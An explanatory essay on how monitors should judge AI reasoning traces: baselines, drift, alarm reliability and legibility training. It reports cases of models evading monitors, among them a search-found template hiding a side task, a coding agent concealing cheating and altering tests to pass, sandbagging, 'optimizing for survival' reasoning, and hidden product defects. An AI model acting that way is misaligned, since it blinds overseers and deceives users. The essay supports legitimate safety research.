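A model facing the same cards might write, "I clear the first column, then the second. Next I clear the sixth, which frees the cards I need. The rest is easy." A check for tidiness would give this trace full marks. But the cells are full after the second column, and the trace omits the only difficult step, which is what to do with the eight of hearts.

A reader can understand every sentence of a trace and still have no idea what the next move is. If the model's final list of moves is correct, the model must have found the solution outside the trace. If the list is wrong, the model has presented a solution it didn't have. Either might be harmless in a card game, but in a task with a forbidden shortcut, the missing step is where the shortcut would be.

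Anthropic's experiments show that a neat reasoning format can conceal a secret task. In SHADE-Arena, one of its sets of tests involving secret side tasks, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded undetected with the standard instructions. The researchers then used an automated search to find better instructions, which made the model reason in a rigid template that left no room to discuss the side task.

Mythos 5's rate of undetected success rose to 9.2 percent, compared with 14.4 percent when the monitor couldn't see the reasoning at all. The template therefore removed most of the protection that reading the trace had provided. A monitor that checked only for messy text would have flagged the card puzzle but not the template.

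The researchers had to search for these instructions, and the successes were concentrated in a few tasks, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 would hide its reasoning this way on its own. But training might accidentally push a model toward doing so. Anthropic discloses that technical errors exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to the reward process in a small fraction of its training episodes, as similar errors had with earlier Claude models.

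## What baseline should a monitor assume?

A monitor should compare a reasoning trace mainly with earlier traces from the same model, on similar tasks and at the same point in the trace. It also needs a fixed set of older traces, because otherwise a model whose writing changes slowly will always look normal. These comparisons detect change, which may or may not indicate a problem.

### Five possible baselines

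| Baseline | What it would flag | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Polished prose | Nearly all shorthand, including harmless notes | Fluent traces that leave out the real reason |
| Human inner speech | Most fragments or almost none, depending on the theory | Private meanings, which are ordinary in people |
| Think-aloud records | Invented jargon, emojis and long loops | Skipped steps and empty traces |
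| The model's own past traces | Sudden changes | Slow changes, and faults the model has always had |
| Other models' traces | Habits peculiar to one model or family | Faults that most models share |

People often judge traces against polished prose without realizing it. This baseline helps find odd words. For example, "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text. But o3 uses such words more on science questions than in tests for scheming, so a monitor that flagged them would raise alarms at a higher rate where the model has less reason to deceive anyone.

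Human inner speech is a poor baseline because researchers disagree about what it looks like, so a monitor could justify calling the same trace normal or abnormal. Sampling studies report that people mostly speak inwardly in full sentences, which would make nearly every clipped trace abnormal. But if Vygotsky was right about "thinking in pure meanings", even a trace with no words could pass as normal.

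Think-aloud records are a better baseline because researchers can count what is in them. But in one large study, almost a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, so a monitor that used people as its baseline would have to accept many traces with no relevant content.

Comparing a model with others helps a monitor spot a habit that belongs to one family, such as o3's loops. However, developers sometimes train new models on older models' output, so two models may share a habit because one inherited it from the other. All models can also become harder to monitor at the same time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute expected. The institute tracks these properties when it tests models before release. A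 new model could therefore be as easy to monitor as its competitors and still be harder to monitor than last year's models.

### Splitting the model's own record

A model's own past traces are the best everyday baseline because they come from the same training and usually the same kinds of work. But a single average over all of them would hide too much variation.

The baseline should depend on position in the trace, because traces often deteriorate as they get longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 often produced nonsensical text when its input or reasoning became too long. In an invented example, a model writes garbled text on 0.1 percent of opening pages and 4 percent of late pages. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 2 percent. If the rate on opening pages rose to 1 percent, it would be ten times the usual rate for those pages, but a monitor using the average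 as its baseline would rate it as better than normal.

The baseline also depends on the task and its language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on maths problems in eight languages. The model kept to the language of the problem in English and Chinese, but not reliably in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. An English sentence in a trace is therefore more surprising after a Chinese question than after a Swahili one. On average, storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced its accuracy and consistency, so traces from different set-ups need separate records.

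Reasoning traces also deserve less trust on easy tasks than on hard ones. OpenAI suggests that the risk of GPT-6 Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since the model can do those without writing much down.

Splitting the record leaves fewer traces in each group, which makes each group's rate noisier. If garbled text normally appears in one trace in 1,000, a group of 1,000 traces will contain three or more garbled ones about 8 percent of the time by chance. With dozens of groups, a monitor would see several false jumps every time it checked.

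The record should cover short and empty traces, such as Astra's, as well as garbled text. A count of strange words would miss them, and it might even fall as traces disappeared, which would look like an improvement. OpenAI is confident that Astra's short and empty traces did not result from changes to the model's architecture, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

### How slow drift becomes normal

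The main weakness of using a model's own record as the baseline is that the record changes with the model. Suppose a developer compares each version only with the previous one and investigates if the rate of odd text has risen by more than 25 percent. A 20 percent rise with each version would never trigger an investigation, but after 20 versions the rate would be about 38 times the original (1.2²⁰ ≈ 38).

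Real changes can be gradual in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a small model whose traces increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. A monitor that compared each day's traces only with the previous day's might have missed the change.

A developer can guard against this with a fixed reference set. The developer saves a set of tasks along with an early version's traces, then runs every later version on the same tasks and compares the new traces with the saved ones.

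The monitor also has to stay fixed. If a developer upgrades its monitor whenever it upgrades its model, the score can stay level while the traces get harder to read, because the better monitor compensates. *Learning to Be Monitored* avoids this by using the same three monitors throughout to compare three models before and after training on the same twelve kinds of task. Using three monitors also helps show whether a result depends on one monitor's quirks.

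A fixed reader will eventually become outdated, so it makes sense to run a newer one alongside it. If only the old reader's score falls, the traces still contain the information but take more skill to read. If both scores fall, the information may be gone, but Baker and colleagues point out that no number of failed monitors can prove this, even though one successful monitor is enough to prove that a trace contains the information.

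The reference set can also be misleading from the start. If a grader accidentally saw the early version's traces during training, those traces may be tidier than they would have been otherwise. The set also can't cover new kinds of work, because its tasks are fixed.

A developer also needs a minimum standard, such as the share of deliberately planted misconduct that the monitor must catch, because a comparison with the past can't show whether the traces are good enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect signs of monitorability, which are how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. The paper forecasts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A decline that matched this forecast would be normal in the sense of expected, but a monitor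 would still catch less.

### GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words

A large change in OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how these baselines work in practice. OpenAI's system card for the model, published in February 2026, reports Apollo Research's results on how much of its reasoning was in a non-Latin script.

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016 percent |
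| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012 percent |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55 percent |

The new model's rate was about 34 times GPT-5's (0.55 ÷ 0.016) and 46 times that of the GPT-5.2 version. If the models were doing similar tasks, the difference reflects a real change in how the model writes, and the developer should find out what caused it.

The 34-fold increase in foreign words is not good evidence of deception. The words often made sense in context, and Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex covertly deceived people at a low rate, comparable to GPT-5's. If foreign words were a strong sign of deception, we would expect deception to have increased too. However, these rates are for whole models, so they can't show whether the few deceptive traces contained more foreign words than the honest ones.

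The model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology or chemistry questions, and in some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This reasoning most deserved attention, but a monitor that concentrated on foreign words could have missed it.

The average also doesn't show how the foreign text was distributed across traces. If every 2,000-token trace contained about 0.55 percent foreign text, or 11 tokens, a rule that flagged any non-Latin text would flag all of them. But if all the foreign text were in traces that were half foreign, only about 1.1 percent of traces would contain any. Foreign words were more frequent when the model was looping, which suggests they were at least somewhat concentrated.

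So a monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex should stop treating an isolated foreign word as unusual, and should be able to read the languages involved. It should still notice a sudden cluster of such words, mainly as a sign that the model is stuck. The developer should keep GPT-5's figure as the fixed reference, so that 0.55 percent doesn't become the baseline for the next model.

### How often would an alarm be right?

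Even if garbled text were more common in traces that involve misconduct, most alarms based on it would be false, because misconduct is rare. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a monitor reads a million traces. The model is doing something seriously wrong in 100 of them, and the rest are fine. One percent of the fine traces contain a garbled passage, and the monitor flags every garbled trace. How useful a flag is then depends on how often the bad traces are garbled.

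| Share of bad traces with garbled text | Bad traces flagged | Good traces flagged | Chance that a flagged trace is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 9,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 9,999 | About 1 in 200 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |

In the first row, garbling is equally common in bad and good traces. A flagged trace is therefore as likely to be bad as any other, so reviewing the flagged traces is no better than reviewing 10,000 picked at random.

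In the second row, garbling is ten times as common in bad traces, which would be a strong association. If reviewers spent five minutes on each trace flagged for garbling, they would need about 834 hours to find ten bad ones, and they would miss the other 90. Even if every bad trace were garbled, about 99 out of 100 flags would be false.

Garbling could also be less common in bad traces. A model trying to hide something might write especially clean prose, in which case a flag for garbling would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong with the trace.

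Figures from monitoring during training can make a monitor's alarms seem more reliable than they would be where bad traces are rare. About 77 percent of the alarms from Baker and colleagues' trace monitor were for one of the two known test-dodging tricks, but those tricks were very common. If only one trace in 10,000 were bad, a much smaller share of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

A garbled passage is more useful when combined with other evidence, such as its appearing just where the model has a reason to hide something. Suppose an automatic check of the model's actions catches 90 percent of misconduct and wrongly flags 1 percent of good traces. If it were run on the flagged traces in the second row, it would flag about nine bad ones and 100 good ones, so about one in 12 would be bad, assuming that garbled traces don't make the check less accurate. But if the check takes little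 compute, it would be better to run it on all million traces, where it would catch about 90 of the 100 bad ones instead of nine.

### Less confidence without more suspicion

An unreadable passage should make a monitor less confident in its verdict, even if the passage gives no reason to suspect the model. A monitor that reports only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" can't convey that lower confidence.

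Suppose again that one trace in 10,000 is bad, and that this rate is the same for readable and garbled traces. The monitor catches 90 percent of bad traces when they are readable but only 10 percent when they are garbled. Among the traces in which it finds nothing wrong, about one in 100,000 of the readable ones is bad, compared with about nine in 100,000 of the garbled ones. Garbling is not evidence that a trace is bad in this example, but it makes the monitor's approval much less reliable.

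Monitors should therefore have a third possible verdict, "can't tell." The response to that verdict should depend on the model's next action. If the model is about to rename a file that someone could easily restore, the developer can record the verdict and let the model continue. If it is about to delete a customer database, the developer should hold the action until another check succeeds.

### What to do with an unreadable trace

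If a monitor can't make sense of a trace, the first thing to try is a better reader, such as a model that knows the languages in the trace. Giving the existing monitor more time to reason may also help. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) reports that a weak monitor became better at monitoring a strong agent when it had more computing power for each case. Another copy of the model that wrote the trace might understand it best, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer would then have to rule out collusion between the two copies. Any reader can also invent a meaning for text that has none.

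The developer can resample, which means discarding the attempt and having the model try again. Baker and colleagues tested this by giving an agent up to 32 attempts at a task to pass the monitor. Halfway through the agent's training, often none of its attempts passed, because it planned so openly to cheat.

Resampling also selects for misconduct that the monitor can't see. Suppose an agent cheats in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor rejects 95 percent of those and none of the honest ones. The monitor then accepts 100 honest attempts and 45 dishonest ones, so 31 percent of the accepted attempts are dishonest. A readable second attempt also doesn't explain the first, since the model may have taken a different approach.

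If the model keeps producing unreadable traces, the developer could switch models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

A monitor can ask a model to restate its trace in plain language, but the restatement is new text written for a reader. Like a person asked about steps they didn't notice, the model may be inferring what it must have done. It may not even recognize its own odd words. When a LessWrong user gave o3 a string of odd words it often uses and asked it to work out their meaning, o3 tried letter counts, ciphers and synonyms, then fell into a loop of the same words. o3 was a poor interpreter of these words, though they may still have had a use in its traces. A restatement is most useful if it contains specific claims that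 someone can check, such as which file the model changed and why.

**Checking the model's actions** works best when software can verify the result, such as by restoring and rerunning the original tests. But actions can be hard to interpret without the reasoning behind them. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 80 percent of the cases in which the model skipped tests, but only 40 percent of those in which it quit the program early. The UK AI Security Institute notes that researchers disagree about whether monitoring actions will be enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that can block or reverse them. An action monitor also can't detect a plan that the model hasn't started to carry out.

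**A monitor can inspect activations.** A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's internal activity, so it doesn't need readable text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used one to predict whether a small model's response to a harmful request would be safe. They averaged its accuracy on safe responses with its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50 percent. On three sets of requests, the probe scored between 68.5 and 74.1 percent, better than two monitors that read the traces.

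That is useful but far from reliable. A probe also needs examples of the behaviour to learn from, and these may not exist for a new kind of misconduct. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, concludes that methods for reading a model's internal activity can't yet replace reading its traces.

### Why rewarding tidy traces can backfire

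Developers could try training models to write more readable traces, but rewarding a model for how its traces look can teach it to hide a problem without fixing it.

Baker and colleagues penalized a coding agent for traces that revealed cheating. After an early improvement, the monitor caught almost none of the cheating that remained. In a typical trace, the agent discussed possible fixes and which files to look at, then changed a test so it would pass.

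The developer has no easy way to stop at the right moment. Baker and colleagues could see when the agent began to hide its cheating because they chose tasks where software could detect the cheating. On most real tasks, a developer would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, which would look like success.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding a model for safe-looking answers can make its traces misleading, even if the monitor never sees the traces during training. The model may learn a general habit of looking safe and apply it to its traces. Also, each token depends on the ones before it, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training therefore reinforces such traces. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem.

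Developers can also put pressure on traces more slowly, by using a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and fixing only those. The cheating that remains will then be the kind the monitor can't detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that this could affect traces over several training runs. Baker and colleagues raised the same concern but had found no evidence of it.

How well a model can disguise its traces depends partly on how much it can control them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their traces. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control.

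### The case for training legibility

Not intervening also has risks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that people used to write or judge nearly all the data that shaped a model's language, but that this is no longer true when training rewards only results. If this makes traces drift, a developer that refuses to intervene may end up with traces nobody can read.

DeepSeek's language reward is a relatively safe intervention. It measures the proportion of words in a trace that are in the intended language. A trace that contains a plan to cheat can earn the full reward if it is written in clear English, so the reward gives the model no incentive to leave the plan out.

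*DeepSeek-R1* tests this reward on the small model whose language drifted without it. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout training. Its maths results changed little, and its coding results were slightly worse.

This drawback is small, but the benefit is limited too, since a trace in one language can still be nonsense. The reward might also remove a useful sign that a model is stuck, because it trains the model not to use foreign words.

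Anwar and colleagues have a more ambitious method, which rewards a trace for being informative about the answer that follows. The model writes several traces and answers for the same prompt, and software calculates how probable each answer is after each trace. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is:

log(probability of the answer after its own trace) − log(average probability of that answer after all the traces)

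For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, because the trace contains no information about the answer.

A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, such as writing "marinade" before every answer that cheats. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the model for changing which answers follow a given trace. If "marinade" didn't lead to cheating before, the model is penalized for giving it that meaning. The method also uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reader.

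The method was tested on models whose traces had been deliberately made worse, including a small coding model trained to cheat without alerting a monitor.

| Coding model | Attempts that cheated | Cheating the monitor caught | Honest attempts it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 percent | 1.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7 percent | 54.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
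| Reward with the penalty | 26.6 percent | 37.4 percent | 3.9 percent |

The monitor stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model. With the full method, the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating, but it raised far fewer false alarms than it did with the version without the penalty.

In another test, a customer-service model had learned to hide product defects, and then to obscure its reasoning, only from training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of being shut down. After the new training, the model denied defects in 24.5 percent of relevant cases, down from 55.6 percent, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of its lies, up from 39.5 percent.

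The method also partly restored the monitorability of traces that a length penalty had made too short. On one set of science questions, it recovered 56.3 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2 percent of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the lost monitorability.

These results are a good reason to reconsider the view that developers should never train traces directly. But the faults were artificial, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work on faults that arise naturally in stronger models. The method also can't guarantee that a model won't learn to hide things selectively.

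The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers sometimes forgo a small gain in capability that would make traces much less legible, although other considerations may outweigh this. For the same reason, a modest reward for keeping to one language seems justified even if it slightly reduces capability. Rewarding a model for passing a monitor does not seem justified, because it makes the monitor less reliable for checking whether the training worked. Developers should test the result of any method with monitors and examples of misconduct that were not used in training.
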